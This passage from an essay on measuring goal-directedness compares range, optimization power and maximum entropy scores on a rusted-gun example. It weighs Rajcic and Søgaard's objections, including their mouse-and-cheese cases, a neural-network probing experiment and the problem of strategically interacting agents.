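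Only the range never gives the rusted gun a positive score. If we take "point at bearing 3" as the gun's goal, its maximum entropy goal-directedness is 3 bits, because it always points there and no other bearing would do. It also gets 3 bits for hitting aircraft if mountains force every pilot onto course 3. Clause (a) excludes both results. MacDermott and colleagues' measure uses a causal model, but it averages over the circumstances that actually arise, and on the mountain route only one does. Including the other seven courses in the model would remove the second result. The first would remain, since the rusted gun points at bearing 3 on all eight courses.

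### What the scores depend on

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, and argue that such scores show only how well a formal model fits a system. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the mouse's cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random wandering and the best possible strategy give the same result. In another there is no cheese, and they object that every behaviour becomes equally goal-directed towards it. This is a weak objection to the measure, because every behaviour then scores zero. If a mouse's movements make no difference to whether it gets cheese, they give us no evidence that it is after cheese.

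Their point about the detail of goals is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a margin. If the same action is best for two goals in every circumstance the model includes, the goals get the same score, as hits and wreckage would for the gun. An investigator also has to think of the second goal before she can design an experiment to tell the two apart.

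Looking inside the system may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than guessing. They concede that a different kind of program might have done better, and two toy tasks are weak evidence about large systems. Still, the result illustrates how many different mechanisms can achieve the same goal.

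The table both supports and limits their conclusion. The gun with two exchanged entries keeps three-quarters of the full score by range and by optimization power, but only half by maximum entropy goal-directedness. Optimization power ranks the rusted gun above the gun that always misses, while maximum entropy goal-directedness ranks it below. No fact about the guns settles which order is right, so an investigator who reports that a system is "1.49 bits goal-directed" has to say which measure, goal and set of circumstances she used. Once she has specified these, the answer depends on the crew and not on her opinion, as with the two clauses.

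Rajcic and Søgaard's last difficulty concerns agents that respond to each other. They put two mice in the grid, each of which has to guess what the other will do, and argue that this makes goal-directedness impractical to calculate in realistic cases. A dodging pilot can cause difficulty even where the calculation is easy. Suppose the pilot and the crew choose at the same moment, and each knows that the other is clever. If the crew favoured any bearing, the pilot would avoid that course, so the crew do best to choose among the eight bearings at random. They then hit one aircraft in eight and score 0 bits, the same as a crew who roll a die because they don't care. The two clauses also fail, because nothing before the shot influences both the course and the bearing.
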